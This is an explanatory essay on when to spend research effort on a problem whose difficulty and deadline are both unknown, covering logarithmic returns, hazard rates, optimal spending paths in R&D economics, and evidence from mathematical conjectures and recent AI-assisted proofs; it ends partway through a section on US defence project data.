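# When to do research on a problem of unknown difficulty with an unknown deadline

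## The decision and the quantities it depends on

The question of when to do research arises in the economics of research and development (R&D) and in the study of large-scale risks. A person or institution has a fixed supply of effort, say one year of a scientist's work, and must decide whether to use it now or later. The problem needs a solution by some date, but nobody knows the date or how much work the solution will take. Examples include a firm racing unseen competitors to a patent and a government that wants a vaccine against a kind of influenza that has not yet appeared. Starting now makes it more likely that the work will be done in time, but waiting lets it draw on what people learn in the meantime and so lowers the risk of working on the wrong thing.

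Economists have studied the question since 1971, when Lucas's *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project* and a separate paper by Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz modelled how a firm should spread its spending over the life of a project. S. W. Hess had already framed R&D budgeting in a similar way in 1962, according to *Optimal Funding Paths for a Class of Risky R&D Projects*. In work on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future), the discussion dates from a 2014 essay by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) then added explicit models for the case in which the date of the risk is uncertain.

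### Difficulty and total effort

The *difficulty* of a problem is the total effort needed to solve it. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt treated it as a single threshold, D. People have no solution until they have put in D units of effort, at which point they have a complete one. Nobody knows D in advance. His examples included building an economically efficient fusion reactor and proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, which claims that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. He contrasted these with giving every child a laptop, which would be expensive but whose cost is fairly easy to estimate because the job repeats one known task many times. With a research question, people may not know the effort required even to the nearest factor of ten. Splitting the question into parts may not help much, since one part can hold nearly all the difficulty.

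*Total effort* means all the work that anyone does on the problem up to the deadline, including work already done. If total effort reaches D by then, the problem is solved. Researcher-years are a convenient unit. Money is a rougher one, because doubling the rate of spending less than doubles the rate at which effort accumulates. The model of a firm's research plan in *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) includes this assumption.

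Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that a single threshold is a simplification, since units of effort differ in quality and researchers have good and bad luck. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models difficulty as a rate instead. The solver thinks up approaches without knowing which are valid and which are flawed. Effort on a valid approach brings a breakthrough at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easier. A run of failures could therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard, and the best policy includes going back to abandoned approaches, which is never worthwhile when the solver knows the difficulty.

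Luck of this sort can be compatible with a threshold. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) considered breakthroughs whose probability depends on current effort and past progress. They noted that this is equivalent to a finish line at an unknown distance if the effects of effort and progress multiply. The planner then cannot tell bad luck from a distant finish line. A threshold does leave out the choice among approaches, and Wu's results depend on that choice. It matters less for deciding when to work than for deciding which idea to pursue.

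Someone with one unit of effort to spend wants to know its *marginal value*, which is how much it would raise the chance of success. If everyone knew D, the marginal value would be zero for every unit except the one that brought total effort up to the threshold. Because nobody knows D, many units each have a small chance of being that one. Suppose that 500 researcher-years give a 40% chance of success and 501 give 40.1%. The marginal value of the 501st year is 0.1 percentage points, although that year will turn out either to determine success or to have no effect on it.

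*Diminishing returns* means that marginal value falls as total effort grows, so a year of work raises the chance of success more when added to 100 other years than when added to 1,000. How fast marginal value falls depends on how a person's beliefs about D are distributed. Cotton-Barratt prefers to approximate returns as logarithmic, which means each doubling of total effort raises the chance of success by the same amount.

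### The deadline, and whether the problem arises at all

The *deadline* is the date after which a solution is worth little or nothing. Plenty of research has no such deadline. A malaria vaccine would be useful in any year, and a delay loses the benefits of the years in between. Cotton-Barratt worked through that case in another essay. A sole funder who spends a dollar on research today instead of a year from now gains a chance of having the answer a year sooner and gives up a year's interest. By the end of the second year the amount of research is the same either way, so later events don't affect the choice. But if there is a deadline, a dollar held back for a year may be spent too late to help.

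Uncertainty about when a problem will arrive is different from uncertainty about whether it will. Astronomers knew that any collision between the asteroid 2024 YR4 and the Earth would come on 22 December 2032, but they did not know whether the asteroid would hit. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the chance of an impact as 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.004% by the end of the month. A small chance of a collision with the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope let NASA (2026) rule that out too.

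Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by multiplying:

expected value of a unit of effort = probability that the problem arises × marginal value

This probability is absolute, so it already accounts for the chance that another catastrophe comes first. If the deadline and difficulty were the same, work on deflecting the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have had nearly 800 times the expected value at a 3.1% chance of impact as at 0.004%.

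### Hazard rates

A *hazard rate* is the chance that something happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Life tables list hazard rates for death. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, a man of 30 has a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, a man of 80 has a 5.6% chance and a man of 100 has a 37% chance. Yet only about 0.4% of newborn boys will die at the age of 100, because only about 1% live that long. The 0.4% would matter to an insurer writing a policy at birth, but a man who has just turned 100 cares about the 37%.

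Decisions about research involve two such rates. The *deadline hazard rate* is the chance per year that the deadline arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. The *success hazard rate* is the chance of success from the next unit of effort, given failure so far. Time drives the deadline hazard and work drives the success hazard, so in a year when everyone is idle the deadline can still arrive but a solution cannot. Kamien and Schwartz defined both. Let F(z) be the probability that z units of effort are enough, and P(t) the probability that the deadline has come by time t. With a prime for the rate of increase,

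success hazard rate = F′(z) / (1 − F(z))

deadline hazard rate = P′(t) / (1 − P(t))

The numerator of each fraction is the chance as it looked at the outset, like the 0.4% in the life table. The denominator is the chance of getting this far without the event, like the 1% of boys who reach 100.

A deadline's hazard rate can be constant or change over time. *Pandemic risk* cites an insurance-industry estimate that an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1.0% chance of occurring each year. If that rate stays constant, the chance of at least one such outbreak in 30 years is between 14% and 26%, and a decade without one doesn't make an outbreak more likely in the next decade.

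Anyone who has to replace today's widely used encryption before a quantum computer can break it faces, by contrast, a deadline that becomes more likely to arrive in the next year the longer it hasn't arrived. The 26 experts surveyed for the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2025) put the chance of such a computer at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The low ends of both ranges imply a hazard of about 3% a year over the first ten years and about 7% a year over the next five. The high ends imply about 6.5% a year and then about 10%.

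### Three cases

People easily run together uncertainty about the date and uncertainty about the work, but the two lead to different plans.

A team whose funding ends on a fixed day has a known deadline and an unknown difficulty. In Kamien and Schwartz's 1971 model of this case, as Grossman and Shapiro describe it, all research had to stop at a date outside the firm's control. A unit of effort adds the same amount to total effort whenever the team spends it before that day, so the threshold alone gives no reason to hurry or to wait. The team may have other reasons to vary its pace, for example the interest on unspent money or what the failures so far imply about the remaining work.

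Stockpiling antiviral drugs against an influenza pandemic is close to the opposite case, with a known difficulty and an unknown deadline. A health ministry can work out what the drugs will cost but doesn't know what year it will need them. In *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, the base case is one pandemic every 33 years, based on three in the previous century, which is a deadline hazard rate of about 3% a year. Kamien and Schwartz treated a commercial version in 1972, in which a firm knows what it would cost to finish by any given date, and that finishing sooner costs more, but not when a rival would finish first. In both cases, the planner has to decide how much to spend on finishing sooner, and more effort adds nothing once the stockpile is full or the product is ready.

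Kamien and Schwartz combined the two unknowns in a 1974 paper. The firm in their model knows neither how much effort its project needs nor when a rival will finish, and it gets nothing if the rival finishes first. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested other races of this kind to them, including the decipherment of the ancient script Linear B, the search for the North Pole and the search for a new result in mathematics. Research against a public danger differs from these races because a rival's success is not the deadline. A vaccine protects people whichever laboratory finds it, so other laboratories' work counts towards total effort. But the planner still faces two separate unknowns, since success requires total effort to reach an unknown threshold by an unknown date. The two interact because a later deadline leaves time for more work.

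### A running example

In this example, a problem is certain to arise, and its deadline will fall either in year 10, with probability 0.2 (the *early scenario*), or in year 30, with probability 0.8 (the *late scenario*). Total effort will reach 100 researcher-years by year 10 and, in the late scenario, 1,000 by year 30. If work starts from nothing today, that is an average of 10 full-time researchers in the first decade and 45 over the next two. The numbers are invented, but it is fairly common for a field to grow before the deadline arrives.

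Nobody knows the difficulty or gets advance notice of which scenario is true. Computer scientists who study decisions under time pressure call such a notice a herald, as in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Here the only information comes in year 10, when the deadline either arrives or doesn't. If it doesn't, the probability that it falls in year 30 rises from 0.8 to 1.

With F(E) for the probability that E researcher-years are enough, the chance of success as things stand is

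0.2 × F(100) + 0.8 × F(1,000)

If someone has one extra researcher-year to give, and giving it will not change how much anyone else works, should they spend it now or after year 10?

If they wait, they will know which scenario they are in, and they may have better tools and a clearer view of what the problem requires, but there is a one-in-five chance that they will have waited too long. Planning for the mean deadline, year 26, does not remove this risk, because the deadline cannot fall in that year and such a plan ignores the early scenario. The answer depends on how steeply F rises near 100 and near 1,000, and therefore on what someone who does not know the difficulty should believe about F.

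## What unknown difficulty implies about the returns to effort

Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is can still estimate how the chance of success grows with effort. In the 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which defined the threshold D, Cotton-Barratt assumed ignorance about D's order of magnitude and derived logarithmic returns.

### From ignorance to logarithmic returns

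Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. Someone with no idea of the order of magnitude should find 10 to 100 about as likely as 100 to 1,000, or as 1,000 to 10,000. This person's beliefs form a flat line on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten has the same width. Because 90% of the numbers in the range lie above 1,000, treating every number as equally likely would make this person 90% sure that the problem needs more than 1,000 researcher-years, which is a strong opinion about its difficulty.

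Cotton-Barratt's rough test for such ignorance is that no range from X to 10X holds more than 30% of the probability, though he allows stricter and looser figures. The range from 10 to 10,000 narrowly fails, because each factor of ten holds a third of the probability. He did not think anyone's beliefs are exactly flat. A person with many small pieces of evidence would have a smooth curve, probably with a single peak, and the curve could not be narrow if the person was unsure of the order of magnitude. The flat line is a crude approximation of that curve, and in the case he drew it was off by a factor of about two at most over the central range. It also needs two ends, because the total probability under an endless flat line would be infinite.

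Let x be the lower end and y the upper end. Statisticians call this distribution log-uniform. The chance that D is no greater than z is the share of the logarithmic scale between x and y that lies below z:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal value is the slope of this curve:

marginal value at z = 1 / (z · ln(y/x))

With x = 10 and y = 10,000, ln(y/x) is about 6.9. The chance of success is 1/3 by 100 researcher-years and 2/3 by 1,000, and each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds no more than going from 100 to 200, but takes ten times as much work. One extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance of success by 0.14 percentage points at 100 researcher-years and by 0.014 at 1,000.

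Using these figures for F in the running example, the chance of success as things stand is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 2/3, or 60%. The bounds are open to dispute, but the marginal value at 100 is ten times that at 1,000 whatever the bounds, as long as both numbers lie within the range. If the lower bound were 1 instead of 10, the chance of success by 100 would rise to 50% and each doubling would add 7.5 points, but the ratio would not change.

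### What failure so far implies

If a team has spent z researcher-years without success and has learned nothing else, dividing the marginal value by the chance of having failed so far gives

success hazard rate at z = 1 / (z · ln(y/z))

| Researcher-years so far | Chance of success by then | Marginal value (percentage points) | Success hazard rate per researcher-year | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, given failure so far |
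|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.22% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.014 | 0.043% | 30% |
| 3,679 | 86% | 0.004 | 0.027% | 69% |
| 9,000 | 98% | 0.002 | 0.11% | 100% |

The success hazard rate falls for a long time and then rises. It is lowest where z · ln(y/z) is greatest. The slope of that expression, ln(y/z) − 1, is zero at z = y/e, which is 3,679 researcher-years in this example. There is an 86% chance that the problem will be solved before that much work has been done.

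The rise is a product of the sharp upper end. A team that has failed for 9,000 researcher-years would have to feel certain of success within the next 1,000, and few teams would. Most would start to suspect that the upper bound was wrong or that the problem had no solution. Let q be the probability, at the outset, that even y researcher-years will not be enough. The success hazard rate becomes

(1 − q) / (z · [q · ln(y/x) + (1 − q) · ln(y/z)])

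If q is above 1/(1 + ln(y/x)), which is about 13% here, the rate falls over the whole range up to y. So a modest doubt about the upper bound is enough to remove the rise, and it also makes the earlier fall steeper.

### Pareto distributions and repeated trials

A person who is ignorant enough may be unable to name any bounds. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion for this case is a distribution that looks the same whatever the unit of effort, which means a power law. Once people have put in z₀ units without success, their beliefs about D follow a Pareto distribution:

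chance that D exceeds z = (z₀/z)^α

success hazard rate at z = α/z

The shape parameter α controls how much probability lies at very high difficulties. If α = 1 and 100 researcher-years of work have failed to solve the problem, there is a 50% chance of success within the next 100 researcher-years and a 9% chance within the next ten. Doubling the total effort has the same chance of success however much work has already failed, whereas in the log-uniform model that chance rises as total effort approaches the upper end of its range.

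Both success hazard rates contain the factor 1/z, and Cotton-Barratt regarded them as broadly in line. He thought that people would find it easier to estimate an upper bound than α. But for someone planning from the outset, the two models differ more than the hazard rates suggest. Under a Pareto distribution, the marginal value of effort falls as 1/z^(1+α), because later effort is more likely to come after the problem has been solved. With α = 0.5, a researcher-year is worth about 32 times as much at 100 researcher-years as at 1,000.

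In 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress was needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any cognitive task. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they concluded that this distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed one with the same median.

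Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, placed the Pareto distribution in a larger family. He treated research as a series of trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance on the first trial and v sets how quickly failures lower it. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for predicting repeated events, is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Applied to years of AGI research, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Davidson preferred a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year, which 64 years of failure lower only to 1 in 364. People who expected a hard problem from the start learn little from early failure.

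The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If a trial is one researcher-year and the field grows exponentially, the forecast concentrates on one period, such as 50 years after the start, and gives less weight to 30 or 70 years. After a thousand years of failure, someone using it would also be as confident as ever of success in the following year. Davidson rejected this definition and defined a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years. He based this on an economic model of technical progress, in which the level of technology A grows at the rate δ · r · A^φ, where r is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. Then A is proportional to R^m, where R is total researcher-years and m = 1/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5, every 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. If each 1% rise in technology has the same chance of bringing the solution, so does each 1% rise in total effort.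 When that chance is known, the success hazard rate is α/z. The factor 1/z therefore follows from an assumption about how technology accumulates, and doesn't require the flat line.

### Where the premises fail

Davidson's work made him suspicious of priors based on simplicity or symmetry, and he recommended starting from the record of similar projects. The log-uniform distribution is based on such a symmetry, so anything specific that people know about a problem should make them rely on the distribution less.

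Researchers may know that a solution needs a minimum amount of routine work. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 researcher-years of routine work, plus an uncertain part that takes 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, as before. Going from 500 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds nothing to the chance of success, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 67 percentage points. Returns look logarithmic again only at much higher totals, where going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 12 points. This is one source of S-shaped returns, which need separate treatment.

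A known but slow method has the opposite effect. Cotton-Barratt imagined a repetitive method certain to work after 100,000 units of effort, with an unknown chance of a shortcut. Returns are roughly logarithmic while people look for the shortcut, and the remaining probability of success is concentrated at 100,000 units. A single threshold for total effort does not fit this case well, because years spent looking for a shortcut do not usually count towards the slow method. A team with a deadline would have to decide when to stop looking and begin the slow method.

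Researchers can also often see that a solution is not close. Nobody believes that another $100 will produce a working fusion reactor today, yet the formulas give it a positive chance of doing so. Cotton-Barratt replied that the chance of immediate success is the wrong quantity for deciding whether to add effort. In the running example, the decision still depends on the slope of F at 100 and 1,000 researcher-years, the totals at the two possible deadlines. Visible progress matters if it changes beliefs about F at those points. If experts can tell that 100 researcher-years will certainly not be enough, an extra researcher-year has no value in the early scenario.

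Many problems have several parts that all need solving. Davidson modelled this by giving each part its own unknown difficulty, while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. The yearly chance of success, given failure so far, started much lower than for a one-part problem, overtook it after 25 to 50 years, and then slowly declined. The models came to agree within a factor of two because the forecaster did not know how many parts remained. Knowing that number would change the forecast a lot. Under Laplace's rule, after 64 years of failure, the chance of finishing within 16 more years is 20% with one part left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three, if success on one part carries no information about the others.

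The same idea reduces the ten-to-one ratio. If a problem has two independent parts, each with a difficulty between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, the chance of solving both is 1/9 after 100 researcher-years on each and 4/9 after 1,000 on each. Additional work is then worth only five times as much at the lower level as at the higher one.

Some problems may have no solution. In a comment under the 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. This lowers the marginal value by the same proportion after 100 researcher-years as after 1,000, so it matters more for whether to work on the problem than for when. Continued failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. In the example, an initial 20% chance of impossibility rises to 27% after 100 researcher-years and 43% after 1,000. The increase is smaller if people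 expected a long project. With Davidson's 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year, 64 years of failure raise the 20% only to 23%.

Treating a best guess of the difficulty as certain can cause a different error. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warned that it can make people overrate their chance of turning failure into success. Suppose a field will reach 1,000 researcher-years without help, the best guess for D is 1,100, and a funder can add 200. If the best guess is treated as certain, the funder's contribution is sure to turn failure into success. If D is instead log-uniform between 10 and 10,000, the contribution raises the chance of success by 2.6 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt replied that the same mistake can also make people underrate their chance. If the best guess were 3,000, the 200 researcher-years would look worthless, although they would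 still add 2.6 percentage points under the log-uniform distribution.

Errors in the upper bound are less serious, because the estimated return depends on the logarithm of the bound. Cotton-Barratt estimated that a dollar of fusion research was worth $22 to society, assuming a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. If spending had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same chance, the estimate would halve.

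### One problem and a field of many problems

For a single problem, logarithmic returns describe only what people should expect beforehand. Across a research field with many problems, the actual returns may also be logarithmic.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that the difficulties in a field are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers take the easiest problems first, returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold rise in total effort adds a similar benefit. This is because a batch of problems with difficulties near 100 takes about ten times as much effort as an equally large batch near 10 and brings about the same benefit. The result also roughly holds if researchers choose the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort. If they work on everything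 at once, returns diminish a little more slowly. He tried this with 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the marginal value of effort by a factor of 1.4, where logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9.

In a 2015 follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt compared the prediction with history. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow by a constant amount each year. He cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who in 1978 had found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt noted that drug approvals in the United States had followed it too, but that the drug figures may have other causes besides easy ideas running out. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and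 found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in young fields.

The difference matters for timing, because under square-root returns extra effort at 100 is worth only about three times as much as at 1,000. Other power laws are possible, and *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects them to the distribution of opportunities in a field. The paper also reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy treats returns as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a power law for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under that power law, a tenfold rise in spending divides marginal value by only 2.4.

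Data on a field are indirect evidence about any single problem in it. If the difficulties of the field's problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a problem picked from it at random has a log-uniform difficulty. But counts of discoveries and drug approvals only roughly measure the number of problems solved, and a problem that people pick for its importance may not be typical of its field.

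### Evidence from long tasks

The best-known measurements of hazard rates in intellectual work concern failure. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared AI agents and people on tasks of different lengths. The 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, according to Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. Ord had suggested that an agent's chance of going wrong in the next minute stays constant throughout a task. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton analysed the data.

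Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate at time t is proportional to t^(k−1). The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. He found k of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With these values, each doubling of the time spent on a task lowers the hazard rate by about 24% for those agents and 35% for people.

These values of k describe how the risk of failure changes with the length of a task whose solution somebody already knows. It would be a mistake to use them for the success hazard rate of research, which measures how often another hour of work solves an open problem. Even for tasks with known solutions, the shape of the curve is uncertain. Ord noted that a log-logistic distribution fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the Weibull estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is only a twentieth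 of the log-logistic estimate.

The two cases may share a statistical mechanism. If some attempts are fragile and others sturdy, the fragile ones fail early, so the average hazard rate of the remaining attempts falls even if the rate for each attempt is constant. The success hazard rate in the log-uniform model similarly falls because the problems that remain unsolved after much effort are mostly hard.

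### Evidence from mathematical conjectures

Data on old conjectures bear more directly on the question, because they record when problems were solved. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 of which mathematicians had settled by January 2012. A constant 1% chance of solution per year fitted the data, but three other kinds of distribution fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette judged the data too sparse for a firm conclusion. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), a similar study for the research group AI Impacts, found a half-life of 117 years, or a chance of about 0.6% per year.

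A constant chance per year can still mean a falling chance per unit of effort. Hisano and Sornette took the number of mathematicians to have grown by about 2% a year. If r people work on a conjecture at first, their number grows at rate g, and the chance of success per year is a constant h, the success hazard rate after z researcher-years is

1 / (r/h + z · g/h)

This has the form of Davidson's formula, with v = h/g. It is nearly flat at first and later falls roughly as 1/z. The 1% estimate gives v = 0.5, and Bergal's estimate gives v of about 0.3.

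The calculation assumes that effort on each conjecture grew along with the profession, but the number of conjectures also grew by about 2% a year. If mathematicians divided their effort evenly among the conjectures, effort per conjecture stayed level and so did the success hazard rate. However, Hisano and Sornette pointed out that conjectures resolved within a few years seldom become famous enough for such a list. Including them would raise the early hazard rate, which would strengthen the case for a falling rate. The record is therefore compatible with a falling success hazard rate but does not establish one.

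Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Their figure matches a 1% yearly rate over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed it. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate over the 12 years from then to 2024 gives only an 11% chance.

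AI systems have since changed the pace of solutions and the kind of data available. Much of the new evidence comes from the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026 the model GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 AI-assisted results, some on much better-known questions such as Erdős's unit-distance problem.

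Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts as well as a list of successes. Even with that count, the rate can be misleading. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an AI screening of 700 Erdős conjectures with 13 positive outcomes, some of which were solutions already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoided this issue by choosing 68 open problems in advance and allowing each AI system $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none, so the best model's cost per solution was roughly $10,000. That figure is an average over problems of very different difficulty. A problem that remains unsolved after $9,000 of attempts is probably harder than most, so spending another $1,000 on it is less likely to produce a solution than the average suggests.

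The experiment used a single budget, so it could not show how success grows with spending. *h1* (2026), which describes an automated theorem prover, plots success against cost separately for several Erdős problems. This comes closer to measuring F, but the cost figures are conditional on success. One problem has no cost figure because all 16 runs on it ended in technical errors. Such data leave out the hardest cases, which determine how fast the success hazard rate falls.

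The AI results also cast doubt on the assumption that effort is a single quantity. According to The Decoder's *ai keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. When a new kind of effort becomes available, decades of failure with the old kind are weaker evidence that a problem is hard, and a forecaster who adds the two kinds together will underestimate the hazard rate of success.

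## How effort should change over time when only the difficulty is unknown

A planner who has estimated the success hazard rate still has to decide how fast to work. Economists model this decision by assuming that hurrying is expensive, that the reward (the *prize*) comes only on completion, and that spending stops as soon as the project succeeds. The planner's schedule therefore applies only while the problem remains unsolved, and the planner may never have to pay for the later part of it.

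### A known difficulty

Lucas worked through four versions of the problem in 1971, with the completion time either known or random and the rate of spending either fixed or variable. In the simplest version with variable spending, the planner knows how difficult the project is. If the planner doesn't discount the future, a steady pace is best, because any burst of speed costs more than a slower stretch saves. With a positive discount rate, later costs count for less, which favours putting off some of the work, though the rising cost of hurrying limits how much. As Grossman and Shapiro describe Lucas's result, spending should rise over time so that the extra effort bought by one more dollar falls at the discount rate.

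If costs are quadratic, so that working twice as fast costs four times as much per year, effort should grow at exactly the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, effort doubles in 14 years and spending quadruples. At completion, the planner should be spending the yearly interest on the prize, which is $5 million a year for a $100 million prize. A more difficult project starts more slowly but reaches the same final rate.

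Under quadratic costs, the value of a project with ℓ units of effort left, after subtracting the cost of finishing it, is

value = (√W − kℓ)²

where W is the prize and k depends on the discount rate and the cost of effort. If W is $100 million and k is 1, a project that needs five units is worth $25 million at the start. Spending begins at $1.25 million a year and reaches $5 million 14 years later.

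Grossman and Shapiro also considered a project with a known number of tasks, each of which takes a random time to complete. Effort should rise after every completed task. A stretch without progress should not change effort, because the planner is in the same position as before.

### An unknown difficulty

When the difficulty is unknown, failure changes what the planner believes about the work still to be done. Let V be the value of the project after z units of effort without success, V′ the rate at which V changes with further effort, h the success hazard rate, u the rate of effort and r the discount rate. The best u satisfies

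rV = maximum over u of { u · [h · (W − V) + V′] − cost per year of working at rate u }

The left side is the yearly interest on the project's value. On the right, each unit of effort has a chance h of replacing a project worth V with a prize worth W, and if it fails, it still changes the project's value by V′. Grossman and Shapiro showed that the best rate of spending always rises and falls with V. Under quadratic costs, this rate equals rV at every stage, which is the interest on the project's current value.

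The path of spending therefore depends on how the success hazard rate changes:

| Success hazard rate as total effort grows | Best spending with discounting and no deadline |
|---|---|
| Rises or stays level, then rises | Rises until success, and the planner never gives up |
| Constant | Constant |
| Falls for a while, then rises | May keep rising, or fall and then recover |
| Falls far enough | Falls, and the planner may give up |

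A planner who foresees a fall in the hazard rate should start reducing effort before the fall begins and increase it before the rate recovers, because V already reflects these future changes.

If working at any speed involves a fixed cost, some pace minimizes the cost per unit of effort. The planner should give up when h · W, the expected prize from one more unit of effort, falls to that minimum. For example, Pareto beliefs with α = 1 give a success hazard rate of h = 1/z, where z is total effort so far. With a prize of $100 million and a minimum cost of $200,000 per researcher-year, the planner gives up after 500 researcher-years. If costs are quadratic with no fixed cost, the planner never stops completely. After a long run of failures, the best rate of effort is then roughly proportional to 1/z, so total effort grows only as the square root of elapsed time.

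Kamien and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion about rising hazard rates in 1971, but in a model with a fixed end date. In their model, planned spending rises whenever the success hazard rate is constant or rising, but may not rise when the rate is falling. Grossman and Shapiro instead found that spending stays constant when the hazard rate is constant. They attributed the difference to Kamien and Schwartz's fixed end date, which makes the problem change as time runs out even when failure provides no new information.

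The end date matters less the further away it is. In *Optimal Funding Paths for a Class of Risky R&D Projects* (1975), Aldrich and Morton proved that as the horizon lengthens, the best rate of spending converges to one that depends only on the effort made so far. They also allowed the prize to change over time. Messica and David later studied such prizes in *Optimal expenditure patterns for risky R&D projects with time-dependent returns*, and found that when the hazard rate of success is constant, the best spending path has a similar shape to that of the expected return. If a solution will be worth less each year, the planner should spend less each year, even though the chance of success per unit of effort hasn't changed.

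### Why a riskier project can be worth more

Suppose one project is known to need five units of effort, and another needs either two or eight with equal probability. Grossman and Shapiro proved that a planner who cares only about expected discounted profit prefers the uncertain project.

The formula for project value shows why. With a prize of $100 million and k = 1, a project that needs five units is worth $25 million. If it needs only two, its value rises to $64 million, a gain of $39 million. If it needs eight, its value falls to $4 million, a loss of $21 million. The loss is smaller because the prize from a long project is already heavily discounted, so a further delay takes away less.

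The planner doesn't learn the difficulty until two units of effort have succeeded or failed, which reduces the advantage without removing it. Just before that point, the uncertain project has a 50% chance of paying $100 million and a 50% chance of becoming a project with six units left, worth $16 million, so it is worth $58 million. After discounting and subtracting the cost of the first two units, it is worth $31.5 million at the start, compared with $25 million for the certain project. Spending is also higher at first. If the work fails at two units, the best rate of spending drops immediately from $2.9 million to $0.8 million a year, which Grossman and Shapiro call a disappointment effect.

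More uncertainty about difficulty can make a project less valuable. In their counterexample, which has no discounting, project A is solved at once with probability 1/4, after L units of effort with probability 1/4, and otherwise needs so much effort that it isn't worth finishing. Project B takes L/2 units with probability 1/2 and otherwise needs the same prohibitive effort as A. Both have the same expected difficulty, but A's is more spread out. If the prize is $100 million and L units cost $20 million, A is worth $35 million and B is worth $40 million. B is worth more because the planner can tell it isn't worth finishing after spending $10 million, compared with $20 million for A.

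Comparing expected difficulties can also mislead someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty. A log-uniform distribution from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years has a mean of 1,446 but a median of 316. Much of the uncertain project's advantage over one that certainly needs 1,446 comes from its good chance of finishing far sooner. A fixed deadline can reverse the preference. If total effort by the deadline will be 1,500 researcher-years, the certain project will succeed, while the uncertain one has only a 73% chance. With 1,000 researcher-years, the certain project has no chance and the uncertain one has a 67% chance.

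### Evidence from defence projects

Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested these predictions on projects run by US defence contractors. The firms paid for the projects themselves but could recover part of the cost from the Defense Department, which reimbursed $1.7 billion of the $3.9 billion they spent in 1983. In return, they filed a report on each project giving its start date, the professional person-years used so far and the number expected in the following year. Most projects were small. Across 4,294 completed ones, the geometric mean was 1.4 years of work by about one full-time professional.

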